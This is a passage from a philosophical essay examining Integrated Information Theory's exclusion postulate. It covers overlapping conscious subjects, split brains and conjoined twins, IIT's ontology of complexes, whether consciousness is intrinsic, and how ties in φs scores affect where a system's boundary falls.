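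The contradiction could be avoided if there were two kinds of togetherness, one for the larger subject and one for the smaller. Mørch replies that we know of only one kind and can't imagine another. Miller suggests instead that experiences can be together for one subject and not for another. Mørch objects that this returns to Descartes's view by treating subjects as separate from their experiences. Miller does not think the contradiction rules out composite minds, and Miller's *The Combination Problem for Panpsychism* (2018) defends a theory on which simple subjects combine into larger ones.

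Luke Roelofs instead drops condition 2, so that any set of experiences that occur together is a subject. In *The Unity of Consciousness, within Subjects and between Subjects* (2016), Roelofs argues that experiences belonging to different subjects can be unified, although probably only if the subjects overlap. This view implies that there are a great many subjects. My visual experience is one, that experience minus a single point is another, and my hunger plus one sound is a third. According to Mørch, Roelofs makes this easier to accept by adding that such sets are subjects only in a minimal sense. They have a point of view, but most are not persons and have no coherent psychology.

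Mørch answers by testing what we can conceive. We can't conceive of a bundle that meets both conditions without there being a subject. But we can easily conceive of a person's visual experiences occurring together, as part of that person's whole experience, without being a subject of their own. Mørch concludes that both conditions belong in the definition.

This counts against Roelofs's definition, because if being a subject just meant being a unified bundle, we should be unable to conceive of a unified bundle that was not a subject. But it doesn't show that condition 2 is necessary for being a subject. Mørch accepts that we may also be able to imagine a person's visual experiences being a subject, and sees no clear contradiction in it. Perhaps some bundles that are part of larger ones are subjects because of some further feature, such as a coherent psychology. To rule out overlap completely,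 Mørch has to show that no such feature could be enough.

### From shared experiences to shared neurons

The bundle argument, if it works, shows that two subjects can't share an experience. Under the exclusion postulate, two conscious systems can't share a neuron, which is a different claim. Suppose that a large region of cortex has one experience, a smaller region inside it has another, and the two experiences have no element in common. Each experience could then meet both of Mørch's conditions, even though the regions share neurons.

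Mørch says that if a unified experience can't have unified experiences as parts, then a physical system with a unified experience can't have parts with unified experiences of their own. This inference assumes that the shared neurons contribute the same elements to both experiences, which is questionable under IIT. In IIT, an experience is identical to the cause–effect structure of a complex, and the calculation treats everything outside the candidate system as background. A unit can therefore have different causes and effects as part of AB than as part of ABC. If both sets were conscious, it would be natural to say that the unit contributed different elements to their experiences.

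Moon defends a premise that could fill this gap, which is that experiences with a shared physical basis must themselves overlap. Moon argues that if the same neurons contributed to both a visual and an auditory experience, we should expect synaesthesia, in which people hear colours or see sounds. But synaesthesia mixes the elements of one person's experience, so it doesn't show that the experiences of two subjects would mix if they shared a physical basis.

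### Why the highest φs should win

Even if conscious subjects could never overlap, we would still need a rule for choosing which of the overlapping candidates is conscious. Mørch says that the argument vindicates the exclusion postulate, but also suggests that other theories could prevent overlap with different rules, such as selecting the largest candidate, the most complex one, or the one that is highest or perhaps lowest on some other scale.

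In the three-unit network, these rules draw different boundaries. IIT selects aB, which has the highest φs. A rule that selects the largest set with any integrated information would choose aBC, and one that selects the smallest would choose a single unit, such as a. A fourth rule could select the set with the highest Φ, on the grounds that the most conscious candidate should be the conscious one. With a way to break ties, none of these rules would allow two overlapping sets to be selected.

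IIT's proponents have a reason for preferring φs to size. If being conscious requires being one thing, a measure of a system's unity is more relevant than a count of its parts. But this reason comes from the principle of maximal existence, and the bundle argument does not support it. Under Mørch's definition, two experiences either occur together or do not, so there are no degrees of togetherness to compare and no reason why the most integrated candidate should be the conscious one. The bundle argument supports at most the first of the two claims that Moon finds in the postulate, that only one of the overlapping candidates is conscious.

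### Split brains and conjoined twins

Real brains may not offer a clear test. Surgeons have treated some patients by cutting the corpus callosum, the band of fibres that connects the brain's two hemispheres. In some experiments, such a patient gives one answer aloud while the left hand, which the right hemisphere controls, points to another. But the hemispheres still seem to share some information.

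Philosophers have proposed that a split-brain patient has two separate consciousnesses, a single one, or two that partly overlap. In the third case, the two consciousnesses might share a pain, while each includes what only one of the hemispheres sees.

Mørch's argument rules out this third interpretation only with the extra assumption that every experience has a subject. Call the two visual experiences L and R, and the pain P. Then L ~ P and P ~ R, but not L ~ R. The set {L, P} fails condition 2 because P also occurs together with R, and {P, R} fails for the corresponding reason. The set {L, P, R} fails condition 1. So by Mørch's definition, these experiences would have no subject. Someone who finds partial overlap credible could therefore reject the definition, but Mørch instead rejects partial overlap and points out that the other two interpretations have independent support.

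Tononi and Koch imagine gradually weakening the roughly 200 million fibres of the corpus callosum. IIT predicts that at some point a tiny further change would split one experience into two, because the whole brain's integrated information would have fallen below that of each hemisphere. If subjects could overlap, this sudden split need not happen. The hemispheres might already have had their own experiences before that point, and the whole brain might still have one afterwards.

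When the right hemisphere becomes conscious depends on which version of the exclusion rule we use. Suppose the left hemisphere scores 8, the right scores 7, and the whole has just dropped to 7.5, with every other candidate lower. The round-by-round procedure selects the left hemisphere and eliminates the whole, then selects the right hemisphere, so there are two subjects. Under the short rule, the right hemisphere is not conscious, because the whole still has a higher score. It would become conscious only when the whole fell below 7.

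It is hard to see how anyone could observe the split. The signals between the hemispheres would barely change at that moment, so there is no reason to expect a sudden change in what the patient says or does. Even two minds in a fully divided brain would be weak evidence for IIT. To show this, Cerullo invented a deliberately trivial theory on which consciousness is information travelling in feedback loops. This theory also predicts two minds after the operation, since each hemisphere has many loops.

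The Hogan twins, Krista and Tatiana, are joined at the head, and their brains are connected. Tatiana can see through both of Krista's eyes, while Krista can see through only one of Tatiana's. Some philosophers conclude that a single experience sometimes belongs to both twins. Mørch has to deny this, and proposes that each twin has her own copy of the experience.

If the twins have two complexes, the exclusion postulate also requires each neuron to belong to at most one of them. This is compatible with what the twins can do, because a signal from Krista's eye could cross the connection and affect neurons in Tatiana's complex without the two complexes sharing any neurons. Mørch notes that even defenders of shared experience accept that the copy interpretation fits the known facts. The twins would say the same things about what they see whether they shared one experience or had two matching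 ones, so their reports are not evidence for one over the other.

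## Which composite things exist on this view

IIT's proponents use the exclusion postulate to decide what exists as well as what is conscious. Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues (*Only what exists can cause*, 2022) and Tononi and Boly (*Integrated Information Theory: A Consciousness-First Approach to What Exists*, 2025) argue that only complexes exist in the full sense, and that tables, bodies and crowds exist only for someone who is conscious of them.

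### Existing for oneself and existing for someone else

A complex exists intrinsically, meaning it exists for itself, whether or not anyone else observes it. Anything else with cause–effect power exists only extrinsically, for a conscious being who can observe and manipulate it. Tononi and colleagues call this division the "great divide of being."

Extrinsic things hold together to different degrees, a rock tightly, an avalanche loosely and a random sample of air molecules not at all. Tononi and colleagues call something an extrinsic entity if its φs is higher than that of most, but not all, of the sets that overlap it. Their main example is the human body, which probably has a higher φs than the same body without a few organs, the body plus its clothes, or the ears plus the shoes. But they expect a region towards the back of the cortex to have a higher φs still, and the body contains that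 region, so the body is not a complex. The same reasoning rules out a crowd, which contains the complexes of its members.

The units of a complex don't exist in their own right either. According to Tononi and Boly, if you and I exist, our neurons do not also exist. Tononi and colleagues base this on a principle of "no free existence", under which each unit can support only one intrinsic entity. They derive it from the principle of maximal existence and two older principles. One is that there must be a reason why an entity is the one it is, and the other is that things with all the same properties are the same thing. The two older principles don't seem to close the gap in the original argument. The pair aB and the network aBC have different properties, and under a permissive rule, the reason both exist could be that each has a positive φs.

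Tononi and colleagues use this ontology to defend free will. They argue that only what exists can cause, so when I decide to raise my hand, I cause the movement and my neurons do not. This depends on the sense of "exist". IIT defines physical existence as cause–effect power, and neurons have that, since making one fire changes what others do. In this sense neurons exist and can cause things. The conclusion about free will needs the stronger sense, in which only complexes exist, but it is much less obvious that only complexes can cause anything. Tononi and Boly say that extrinsic existence is not "fake", yet they also call the existence of neurons as such an illusion.

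### Ontological dust

Most complexes are probably tiny. Tononi and colleagues expect the cerebellum and parts of the prefrontal cortex to form many small complexes, which they call "ontological dust." Tononi and Boly add that the rest of the body probably consists of trillions more and an apple is a tight aggregate of dust. The main complex also breaks up into dust in dreamless sleep, even though the sleeper's weight, temperature and organs stay much the same.

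The smallest possible complex is a single unit, such as F in the eight-unit network, which qualifies because its current state affects its own next state. Barrett and colleagues note that IIT allows an experience to have only one component, but not zero. A single unit may still have parts in the ordinary sense. If neurons are the right grain, one neuron could be a single-unit complex even though it contains a vast number of molecules.

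The maximum possible quantity of consciousness, Φ, rises extremely fast with size. Tononi and Boly give upper limits of 14 ibits for a complex of two units, about 5,000 for four units, and about 10^(10^307) for 1,024 units. They say that dust is not conscious in any meaningful way, just as −270 °C is not warm even though it is above absolute zero.

This comparison makes dust easier to accept as a claim about consciousness than about existence. Consciousness comes in degrees, but the great divide of being is all or nothing, because a thing either exists for itself or doesn't. The noisy pair {G,H} exists for itself with a φs of 0.06, while a living human body does not.

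### An answer to van Inwagen's question

Van Inwagen asked when several objects compose something. This ontology implies that several units compose a further thing exactly when they form a complex. So composition sometimes happens, but rarely on the scale of everyday objects.

Van Inwagen's own answer, that objects compose something only when their joint activity constitutes a life, is similarly restrictive. Both rules exclude tables, but they disagree about much else:

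| Does it exist in the full sense? | Van Inwagen | IIT |
|---|---|---|
| A table | No | No |
| A human body, awake | Yes | No, but a complex in its brain does |
| The same body in dreamless sleep | Yes | No, it is an aggregate of dust |
| A liver cell | Yes | Perhaps, as a speck of dust |
| A neuron in the main complex | Yes | No |

The last row shows that van Inwagen's rule allows nested composites, since a living cell can be part of a living animal.

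IIT draws sharper boundaries than van Inwagen's rule, which depends on what counts as a life. Life has borderline cases, such as viruses and dying animals, and it is often unclear whether an atom in a recently eaten meal is part of the organism yet. Van Inwagen accepts that being a part can be a matter of degree. Under IIT, once the grain is settled and every candidate has an exact φs, each unit either belongs to a given complex or does not. The exclusion postulate would also solve the problem of the many for conscious beings, because two sets of neurons that differ by only one member overlap, and overlapping sets cannot both be complexes.

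Because IIT draws sharp boundaries, a small change in φs can end something's existence. On van Inwagen's rule, an organism survives dreamless sleep because its life continues, but according to Tononi and Boly the sleeper ceases to exist intrinsically. They also say that what exists is a structure in the present moment, perhaps 30 milliseconds long, and not a process. A life is a process, so van Inwagen's rule applies naturally to something that lasts for years. IIT needs a further account of what makes this morning's complex and tonight's complex the same person.

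IIT's rule may not describe composition at all. In van Inwagen's sense, a composite exists along with its parts, but in IIT the units stop existing in their own right when they form a complex. Mørch's *Is IIT compatible with Russellian panpsychism?* classifies IIT as a kind of fusion view, on which small minds blend into a larger one that replaces them. If the parts of a composite must exist in the same full sense as the whole, units never compose anything in IIT. The whole does have parts of another kind, however. Tononi and colleagues say that the contents of an experience, such as its colours and sounds, exist absolutely within it.

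### Does every piece of matter belong to a complex?

Barrett and colleagues claim that IIT implies that conscious patches tile space and time. On their account, every piece of matter contributes to exactly one patch at any moment, and most patches are dust. Tononi and Boly similarly describe a procedure that assigns units to complexes until no units are left.

The formal rule does not guarantee that every unit belongs to a complex. Zaeemzadeh and Tononi (2024), in *Shannon information and integrated information*, state that a candidate complex must have a φs above zero, and that a set of causally independent units has a φs of zero. If units A and B copy each other, and a third unit, C, copies A but affects nothing, the pair {A,B} is a complex with a φs of 2. C alone has a φs of zero because its current state makes no difference to its own past or future. Any larger set containing C also has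 a φs of zero, because cutting C's outputs changes nothing. So C belongs to no complex. A chain of units in which influence runs only forwards, and no unit affects itself, contains no complexes.

Barrett and colleagues assign each piece of matter to the patch containing it that has the highest φs. This rule differs from the exclusion rule, as the earlier example of J, K, L and M shows. The highest-scoring set that contains L is {K,L}, which scores 0.4, but {K,L} is not a complex because it overlaps {J,K}, which scores 0.5. Assigning each unit to its highest-scoring set would give J and K the set {J,K}, L the set {K,L} and M the set {L,M}. These sets overlap, so they do not form a tiling.

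The round-by-round procedure leaves no gaps, except where there are ties, if we also assume that every unit has a positive φs on its own. Any unit left over can then become a single-unit complex. Perhaps the smallest units of matter all influence their own next states, but that is a question for physics that the exclusion postulate does not settle.

The gaps also affect whether IIT implies panpsychism, which Mørch defines as the view that every physical thing is conscious, is made of conscious parts, or is part of a conscious whole. C meets none of these conditions. Mørch says that IIT does entail panpsychism, but only because even protons and neutrons have a little integrated information, which is an additional claim about matter.

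### Can the world exist without an observer?

IIT's proponents are realists about the world outside experience. According to Tononi and Boly, the best explanation of why a room looks the same after I close and reopen my eyes is that the room was there all along. They accept that nobody can disprove solipsism, the view that only my own experience exists, but say it explains nothing.

Cea, Negro and Signorelli (2023), in *The Fundamental Tension in Integrated Information Theory 4.0's Realist Idealism*, argue that this realism conflicts with the rest of the ontology, which treats consciousness as primary and the physical world as merely "operational", a matter of what observers can do and see. In their essay, Tononi and colleagues assume that some things exist independently of my experience and persist while I sleep, but later say that things other than complexes exist only "vicariously", from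 the perspective of something conscious. If I fall into dreamless sleep, my body continues to exist for a friend who is watching, but it is unclear whether it still exists if the friend leaves.

Cea, Negro and Signorelli raised a related problem in a later paper, *Only consciousness truly exists?* (2024). If only conscious entities truly exist, they seem to depend on, and be built from, things that do not truly exist. For example, the early universe contained no large complexes, but its stars produced many of the atoms now in human brains.

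Tononi and Boly do not respond to these papers directly, but their note on the philosopher George Berkeley suggests a reply. Berkeley held that to be is to be perceived. Tononi and Boly say they do not deny that the apple on the table exists extrinsically, as an aggregate of dust. Each speck is a complex, so it exists for itself. The specks therefore remain when everyone leaves the room, and only their status as one apple depends on an observer. The same could be true of the early stars.

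This reply is reasonable, but it requires the tiling claim or something close to it. A unit like C belongs to no complex, so it is not even dust, and it would exist only for an observer. If real matter contains such units, IIT's proponents have to say either that the units' existence depends on observers or that some things fully exist without being conscious.

The reply also leaves the status of neurons unresolved. Tononi and colleagues treat neurons as an operational basis from which a researcher can work out what exists, and they describe physical facts as conditional probabilities of the form "if I do this, I see that." But someone dreaming alone in a locked room has a complex with a definite boundary, even though nobody is manipulating their neurons. Facts about how those neurons would respond must therefore hold without any observer, and it is hard to see why the neurons should not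 exist independently of observers too. Treating realism as only a guideline for research, a defence that Cea and colleagues reject, does not help, because the dreamer's boundary does not depend on anyone doing research.

### Composition in general, or only conscious composition?

The exclusion postulate by itself determines only which sets of units are conscious. To conclude that tables don't fully exist, IIT's proponents need the further premise that only what exists for itself genuinely exists. Tononi and Boly defend this premise by asking in what sense a universe without consciousness would exist, since it would not exist for anyone. They quote the physicist Erwin Schrödinger, who compared such a world to a play before empty benches.

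The argument seems to conflate the absence of experience and knowledge with the absence of everything. In a universe without consciousness, nobody would experience anything or know that anything existed, but it doesn't follow that nothing would exist, and a realist has particular reason to reject the inference. Someone could therefore accept everything the rule implies about consciousness and still believe in tables. Mørch's definition of panpsychism allows for this, since it counts tables as physical things that are conscious only in their parts. On this reading, the rule determines when several units form one mind but leaves van Inwagen's question about tables open.

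IIT's proponents could try to answer that question with their looser category of extrinsic entities. But they don't say how many overlapping sets count as "most", and a table and the same table minus one atom would presumably both qualify. The problem of the many would then return for tables, because this category lacks the ban on overlap that gives complexes their unique boundaries.

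## Whether being a maximum depends on the surroundings

According to IIT's proponents, a complex exists for itself, whether or not anyone observes it. But a set of units is a complex only if it scores higher than competing sets, some of which include units outside it. A change outside a system could therefore end its consciousness without altering anything inside it. David Chalmers raised this problem in a footnote in 2016, and *Is Consciousness Intrinsic?* (Mørch, 2019) examined it in detail.

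The problem comes from rivals such as {A,B,H}, which share units with the ring {A,B,C,D,E} but also include units outside it. Rivals entirely inside a set do not cause this problem. When the ring scores higher than its own part {C,D,E}, both sets consist of the ring's units. Under the round-by-round procedure, even a set that shares no units with another can affect whether the other is a complex. In the example of J, K, L and M, {L,M} stopped being a complex when the score of {J,K} fell.

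The exclusion postulate implies that consciousness can depend on the brain's surroundings even when they don't affect the brain. This differs from the way people pass out when someone removes the oxygen from a room, which happens only because the lack of oxygen affects their brains. It is more like being the tallest person in a room, which someone stops being when a taller person walks in, even though their own height hasn't changed.

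Mørch gives two examples. In the first, a severed corpus callosum heals, and the whole brain's score rises until it exceeds that of each hemisphere. Each hemisphere then stops being a separate conscious system, even if nothing within it has changed. In the second, someone connects ten brains in a grid and keeps adding more. IIT implies that the score of a suitably connected grid grows with its size, so the grid might eventually outscore each brain in it, perhaps when the trillionth brain joins. Every brain would then lose its own consciousness at once, including brains that no signal from the new one had reached. Tononi told Mørch that noise in the connections would stop the grid's score from growing indefinitely. Mørch replies that a noiseless grid is still possible in principle, and that a real grid of simpler conscious things might outscore its members.

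### The duplicates argument

Blackmon (2021), in *Integrated Information Theory, Intrinsicality, and Overlapping Conscious Systems*, turns the problem into an argument about physical duplicates, which must share all their intrinsic properties. The argument has four steps:

1. T is a brain region that forms a complex, and S is a part of T. Under the exclusion postulate, S is not conscious.
2. S* is a physical duplicate of S. It is not attached to the rest of T, but simple devices send it exactly the signals that S receives, at the same times.
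3. No set that overlaps S* has a higher score, so S* is conscious.
4. S and S* are physical duplicates, but only S* is conscious. So consciousness is not intrinsic.

In the eight-unit network, for example, unit A has a φs of about 0.005 on its own, but it is not a complex because it is part of the ring. Suppose its duplicate, A*, gets the same inputs from seven signal generators that A* cannot affect. Any set containing A* and a generator has a φs of zero, because cutting A*'s outputs to the generator changes nothing. A* alone still has a φs above zero, because its current state slightly affects its next one. So A* is a complex, though a very small one, while A is not.

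IIT's proponents could reply that S does not exist in its own right, so nothing there lacks a property that S* has. But S would exist in its own right if its surroundings were different, so the same problem arises for existence instead of consciousness.

Blackmon draws two further consequences. The first is that if the exclusion postulate is true, zombies, which are unconscious physical duplicates of conscious beings, are physically possible, and simple ones probably exist. Philosophers usually claim only that zombies are conceivable. Powerful neuroscientists could turn you into one by embedding the conscious part of your brain in a higher-scoring system while keeping that part's behavior exactly as it would have been.

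A second consequence is that if you knew that IIT was true and that you were conscious, you could infer that no larger system containing you had a higher score. Your duplicate, embedded in a higher-scoring system, would make the same inference and be wrong. IIT's proponents can answer that your evidence is your experience, which the duplicate lacks. It is still strange that you could learn so much about the rest of the universe by introspection.

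### Houses, rocks and conscious beings

Many ordinary properties depend on surroundings in a similar way. Sider (2001), in *Maximality and Intrinsic Properties*, considers a house minus one of its windows, which is a very large part of a house but not a second house. If the window had never existed, the same walls and roof would have been a house. Sider calls such properties maximal, which roughly means that large parts of a thing with the property do not have it. Being a rock is another example, since a rock-shaped portion of a boulder is not a rock until it breaks off.

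Merricks (1998), in *Against the Doctrine of Microphysical Supervenience*, argues that consciousness is intrinsic, because a conscious being could be the only thing in existence. Suppose a woman loses a finger. Just after the accident, her remaining atoms compose a conscious person. Just before it, the same atoms had the same arrangement but made up only part of her. If consciousness is intrinsic and depends only on a thing's atoms and their arrangement, that part was conscious too, so there were already two conscious beings before the accident. Merricks finds this absurd and concludes that consciousness, though intrinsic, does not depend only on atoms and their arrangement.

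Sider (2003), in *Maximality and Microphysical Supervenience*, replies that a rock could also be the only thing in existence, yet being a rock is not intrinsic. On Sider's view, consciousness is maximal, so the woman minus her finger is not conscious while the finger is attached. Sider calls this part of her "conscious*" because it has everything else that consciousness requires, including a working brain. According to Merricks (2003), in *Maximality and Consciousness*, this reply only changes the vocabulary. If the chair contains countless beings that all have the woman's inner life, each haircut would still end some of them, even if only the largest is called "conscious".

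Sider's account makes it easier to accept that consciousness depends on surroundings, because a thing that fails to be maximal loses only a label. Under IIT's exclusion postulate, however, an excluded set has no experience at all. Sider agrees with Merricks that it would be bizarre if a single atom could make the difference between a full range of experiences and "having the consciousness of a doorknob," but IIT allows a small change outside a system to make a difference of this kind.

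### Mørch's trilemma

Mørch argues that almost every theory of consciousness faces a version of the problem, because these three claims cannot all be true:

- Intrinsicality: being conscious is an intrinsic property.
- Non-overlap: no two conscious systems share a part.
- Reductionism: consciousness consists of more basic properties.

Global workspace theory, for example, leads to overlapping workspaces, because a workspace minus one neuron is usually still a workspace. A theorist could say that only the largest workspace is conscious, but whether a workspace is the largest depends on what is attached to it.

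Choosing the smallest workspace would avoid this dependence, since it requires looking only at a system's parts. Mørch rejects the idea because a child's consciousness grows with its brain, whereas the smallest workspace need not grow. Another problem, which Mørch does not mention, is that two workspaces with no smaller workspace inside them could still share some neurons.

The simplest option for IIT's proponents is to reject intrinsicality. Mørch suggests that dependence on distant things seems worse than it is because people confuse it with causation at a distance. If a taller person enters a large hall, someone at the far end can stop being the tallest person there without any signal reaching them. But losing consciousness, unlike losing that status, changes what someone is like, because it ends their experience. The comparison therefore shows that dependence on distant things is coherent,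 but not that it is plausible for consciousness.

Blackmon rejects non-overlap instead, and points out that a physical system and its parts can each have a mass, a volume and a temperature. Blackmon also cites the Wada test, in which doctors anaesthetise one hemisphere of the brain at a time before surgery to locate language and memory. One patient recalled having no words while the left hemisphere was asleep. According to Blackmon, the right hemisphere presumably noticed the loss, and must have been conscious before the anaesthetic to notice it. If so, it was conscious while it was part of a larger conscious brain.

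Another possible explanation, based on the exclusion postulate, is that the complex shrinks to the waking hemisphere and keeps some of the whole brain's memories. Blackmon objects that these memories would then be either false or memories of another conscious system's experience. But if only momentary structures exist, as Tononi and Boly hold, every memory is of an earlier structure's experience, so the Wada test raises no new difficulty. The test therefore gives little reason to prefer overlap to exclusion.

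Mørch notes that dropping the exclusion postulate would also require IIT's proponents to explain dreamless sleep differently, since a sleeping brain still has some integrated information. They might have to say that sleepers are dimly conscious but don't remember it afterwards.

Dropping the postulate would not fully restore intrinsicality either, because a system's own score depends on background conditions. We can see this by adding a third unit, Z, which always keeps its current state, to the earlier pair A and B. A turns on if B is on or Z is off, and B turns on if A is on or Z is off. In this example, A and B have been on all along.

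| State of Z | What A and B do next | What would happen if B had been off | φs of {A,B} |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | Stay on | A would turn off | 2 |
| Off | Stay on | A would stay on | 0 |

A and B behave the same way in both cases. Z affects only what they would have done if their states had been different, but this is enough to reduce their score from 2 to 0. The exclusion postulate does not cause this drop, because no competing system has a higher score. According to Mørch, Tononi accepts that background conditions alone can change a system's score.

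Blackmon suggests looking for an intrinsic property that underlies the score, as mass underlies weight. In this example, it might be the complete rule that A and B follow, which covers both states of Z. But the rule is the same whether Z is on or off, so a theory based on it alone would give the same result in both cases.

The third option is to reject reductionism. Consciousness could be a further property that arises by a law of nature whenever a set of units becomes a maximum. An experience could then be intrinsic even though its cause is not. The usual objection is that such experiences would have no effects, since physical causes already seem to account for everything the body does.

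Mørch prefers the fusion view, on which the larger mind takes over the role of the small minds it replaces. This requires fundamental laws of fusion, which might have to operate at a distance, but IIT's proponents already accept something close to panpsychism. Blackmon objects that S and S* would still be physical duplicates that differ in consciousness. Mørch could reply that they are not duplicates in every respect if consciousness is a basic property. Either way, the boundary is not intrinsic, even if the fusion view makes experience intrinsic, because the surroundings still determine which units fuse.

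### Groups that outscore their members

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel applies the problem to groups. Suppose each person in a large group has a score of 8 and the group as a whole has 7.99. Two strangers in the group then exchange one more message, which raises the group's score to 8.01. If no other set scores higher, the group becomes a complex, and its members are no longer conscious subjects. Their behaviour hardly changes, and they still say they are conscious.

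Schwitzgebel's example is an election with so many voters and ballot measures that the electorate scores higher than the people in it. This is doubtful by IIT's standards, because votes flow from the voters to the count, and unless something flows back, the electorate and the count together have a φs of zero. Even with feedback, such a loosely connected network probably has a weak link that keeps its score far below that of a brain. But a low score for real electorates doesn't answer the objection, because the theory still implies that a sufficiently integrated group would end its members' consciousness.

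IIT's proponents can say that consciousness would not disappear in such a case, because the group would now have an experience. They also deny that behaviour is a reliable guide to consciousness. Oizumi and colleagues accept that an unconscious system could respond to every input exactly as a conscious one does. But they had in mind systems with different internal wiring, whereas the people in Schwitzgebel's group have the same brains before and after the message. Schwitzgebel thinks beings so similar in behaviour, organisation and evolutionary history should not differ in whether they are conscious.

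The objection is also a problem for Tononi and colleagues' defence of free will, which holds that I, not my neurons, cause my hand to rise. At 8.01, I would no longer exist as a subject, so something else, presumably the group, would have to be the cause, even though the same neurons fired in the same order.

In 1978, the philosopher Ned Block imagined the people of China using radios to act as neurons, so that together they reproduced the organisation of a mind. Such a group would be much better integrated than an electorate. Block used the example to challenge functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by the role it plays in a system. He doubted that the nation would feel anything, even if it had the same functional organisation as someone in pain. Another philosopher, Hilary Putnam, had tried to stop functionalism from counting a swarm of bees as one creature in pain by adding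 a rule that conscious systems cannot have conscious parts.

Under IIT, whether the nation or its people are conscious depends on their φs scores. Suppose each person can count as a single unit and follows the rule of one neuron exactly. Since φs depends only on the units' transition probabilities and current states, the nation has the same score as the set of neurons it imitates. If that score is 9 and each person's score is 8, the nation is conscious and its people are not, which is the opposite of what most of us would expect.

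Now suppose the imitated brain falls into dreamless sleep. The nation's score drops sharply, and its people become conscious again, although they have been following the same instructions throughout. They would not remember a gap, because their brains had been recording events as usual.

### Two meanings of "intrinsic"

Barrett and colleagues defend IIT by distinguishing two meanings of "intrinsic". They accept that matter outside a system can determine whether the system is conscious. But they argue that the intrinsicality axiom means only that consciousness doesn't depend on any external observer's point of view, so it doesn't conflict with the exclusion postulate. Mørch similarly takes the axiom to mean that experience exists for the one who has it, which leaves open whether experience also depends on other things.

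This reply removes the apparent contradiction between the two axioms. It also satisfies the first of the four tests for a boundary, because no one's interests affect which set has the highest score. The second and third tests require a boundary to be unique and independent of the chosen description. The reply is compatible with both tests but does not show that IIT's boundaries pass them. Whether they pass depends on what happens when candidates tie and on whether the rule picks out a single best description.

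The reply gives up the fourth test, which requires the system itself to fix its boundary, and accepts that exact duplicates can differ in whether they are complexes. This is a serious concession for a theory whose proponents, including Oizumi and colleagues, call experience an intrinsic property of a complex. It also means that nobody could establish that a system is conscious by studying that system alone, because they would have to rule out every higher-scoring system that overlaps it and extends beyond it.

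## What happens when candidates tie

The exclusion postulate picks out one boundary only if one candidate has the highest φs, but overlapping candidates could tie for the highest score. Ties can also occur within the calculation for a single candidate, for example between two cuts or between two possible causes of a unit's state. These ties can leave the candidate's score unclear.

### Three identical units

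Suppose A, B and C are all off, and each unit gives a weight of 0.5 to each of the other two and none to itself. The units follow the rule from the eight-unit network with k set to 1. A unit therefore stays off with probability 0.73 if both others are off, 0.5 if one is on, and 0.27 if both are on.

The 2023 formulas give each pair a φs of 0.20. Cutting a pair in one direction loses 0.10 ibits, and cutting it in both loses 0.20. The ratios tie, so the larger loss counts. The whole network scores 0.17, because its weakest link is the set of outputs from any one unit to the other two. Single units score zero. The three pairs therefore tie for first place, and each overlaps the other two.

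Under the 2008 version of the theory, all three pairs and the whole network would count as complexes, because none of them lies inside a higher-scoring set. Complexes can no longer overlap, so the theory now needs a rule for ties.

In *System Integrated Information*, overlapping candidates that tie for the top score exclude each other because none of them is definite, and the search continues without them. The paper's algorithm removes only the tied candidates, whereas when a single candidate wins, it also removes everything that overlaps the winner. The whole network therefore stays in the search and becomes the complex. Albantakis and colleagues similarly choose the next best candidate that is unique. Tied candidates that share no units don't exclude each other, so they can all be complexes.

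The rule avoids an arbitrary choice, since nothing about the three units favours one pair over another. But it fits badly with the principle that what exists is what exists the most. The whole network exists with a score of 0.17, while three overlapping sets with scores of 0.20 don't exist. Under the short form of the exclusion rule, this network would contain no complex, because every candidate overlaps another with an equal or higher score.

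### A small change in the wiring

A change of any size, however small, can move the boundary in this network. The table gives the approximate scores after a tiny change:

| Connections | {A,B} | {A,C} | {B,C} | {A,B,C} | Complex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.17 | {A,B,C} |
| A to B and B to A equally strengthened | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.17 | {A,B} |
| Only A to B strengthened | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.17 | {A,C} |
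| All six slightly different | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.17 | {A,B,C} |

In the second row, A and B still affect each other equally, so their score barely changes. But A now gets a stronger input from B than C does, which makes the two one-way cuts of {A,C} slightly unequal. The cut with the smaller effect becomes the only minimum partition, and the pair's φs falls from 0.20 to 0.10. The same happens to {B,C}, so {A,B} has the highest score and C is no longer part of the complex. The third row is stranger, because strengthening the connection from A to B makes {A,C} a complex, even though {A,C} doesn't contain that connection.

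These jumps come from the rule for tied partitions. If the smaller loss counted instead, every pair would score about 0.10 in all four rows and the whole network would always have the highest φs. But φs would still not be continuous in general, because it is the undivided loss of the cut with the lowest ratio. In the earlier ten-unit example, one cut affected 9 possible connections and another affected 50. If both had a ratio of 0.1, their losses would be 0.9 and 5 ibits, so a tiny change that switched the minimum partition from one cut to the other would make φs jump between those values.

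Even if every score changed smoothly, the highest-scoring set could change suddenly. If {A,B} scores 0.301 and {B,C} scores 0.300, a slight drop in {A,B}'s score moves the boundary from one pair to the other. If the two pairs tie exactly, the rule excludes both, and a third set may become the complex.

None of this makes the boundary indefinite, since each exact wiring still has one answer. Exact ties should also be rare among real neurons, whose transition probabilities are unlikely to match to every decimal place. (Networks of identical logic gates are different, because their probabilities are all 0 or 1 and a symmetrical arrangement can tie exactly.)

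The discontinuity still counts against the theory. In the three-unit network, C loses its place in the complex at once, with almost no physical change anywhere, and the maximum number of causal relations in the complex falls from 127 to 7. A single vote can decide an election, but only because people have agreed to give the whole office to whoever gets the most votes, and a boundary in nature can't rely on such an agreement. A breath of wind can also determine which ocean a raindrop on a mountain ridge reaches, but the drop gets there through a long series of physical changes.

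IIT's proponents could reply that we have no reason to expect consciousness to vary smoothly with wiring. That is fair, but Albantakis and colleagues also describe φs as a measure of irreducible existence. If existence comes in degrees, two sets with almost equal φs should exist to almost the same degree, but under the exclusion postulate one exists fully and the other does not exist at all.

### Several causes with the same score

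In the 2014 version of the theory, ties inside the calculation could affect the boundary more directly. Oizumi and colleagues selected complexes by Φ, which they calculated from the causes and effects of every mechanism in a candidate. A mechanism is a subset of the candidate's units in its current state. Its possible causes involve the past states of different subsets, called purviews. They assigned each mechanism the cause purview with the most integrated information and chose its effect purview in the same way.

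Several purviews can tie. Krohn and Ostwald (2016), in *Computing Integrated Information*, found an example in the three-gate network that Oizumi and colleagues used to present the theory. One of the gates is an OR gate, which turns on if at least one of its inputs is on. In the example the gate is on, and its cause could be the past state of one input, the other input, or both together. All three options have a value of 0.167, but they imply different probabilities for the network's past states. Φ depends on those probabilities as well as on the tied value, so the choice of purview can change Φ.

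Hanson and Walker (2023), in *On the non-uniqueness problem in integrated information theory*, measured how much such choices matter by modifying PyPhi, the standard software for calculating Φ, to follow every option whenever there is a tie.

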